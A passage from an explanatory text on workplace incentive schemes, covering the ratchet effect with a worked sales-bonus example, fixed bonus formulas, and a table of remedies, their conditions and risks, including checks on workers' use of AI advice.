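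Each replacement takes time to design and explain, and makes results from different years harder to compare. Replacements are unnecessary in the model if the employer and worker both value their future together highly enough, because the employer can then credibly promise a bonus large enough to keep the worker doing both tasks. Li and colleagues compare their predictions with cases such as the job-training system but do not test them on data.

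Employers more often keep the measure and raise the target. This can cause the *ratchet effect*, in which people hold back because a good result now will make the next target harder. Suppose a salesperson earns $100 for each sale above the previous year's total, which was 100, and can make 110 sales a year with extra effort worth $600. The salesperson earns a $1,000 bonus in the first year, but the same effort earns nothing in later years because the bonus then starts at 110 sales. Over five years, the salesperson would receive $1,000 for effort worth $3,000. Working hard only every other year would pay better, because each poor year would lower the starting point for the next.

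If the starting point stayed at 100 for all five years, the same effort would earn $5,000, and the salesperson would have reason to make that effort every year. Jensen thought there was no perfect solution, but he recommended fixing bonus formulas several years ahead, with any expected growth built in, so that a person's own results don't change them. A poor forecast then hurts the company. In a boom the company pays for sales that took no extra effort, and in a slump even good staff may earn nothing and leave.

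### Conditions and risks

Some of these remedies can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a company that moves to straight-line pay could also ask managers to judge the work that a commission leads people to neglect.

| Remedy | Condition for success | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards or plain salary | People do useful work without a bonus | Less effort, and good staff leave |
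| Straight-line pay | The employer can audit results, and the line has no bends | Higher pay bill and more neglect of uncounted work |
| Several measures | The employer knows each measure's faults and sets sensible weights | Gaming of the new measure |
| Uncertain weights | Workers dislike risk, and the employer needs a balance of tasks | Unequal pay for equal work, and loss of trust |
| A manager's judgment | Staff believe the company will keep its promises | Favouritism and inflated ratings |
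| Sentinel tasks | Workers can't recognise them without checking | Needless reversals of correct AI advice |
| Rewards that vary by case | The employer knows where people improve on the AI | Relabelled cases and less care on the rest |
| Replacing measures | New measures have different weaknesses | Cost, confusion and broken comparisons |
| Revising target levels | Revisions don't depend on a person's own results | The ratchet effect if they do, and bad forecasts if they don't |
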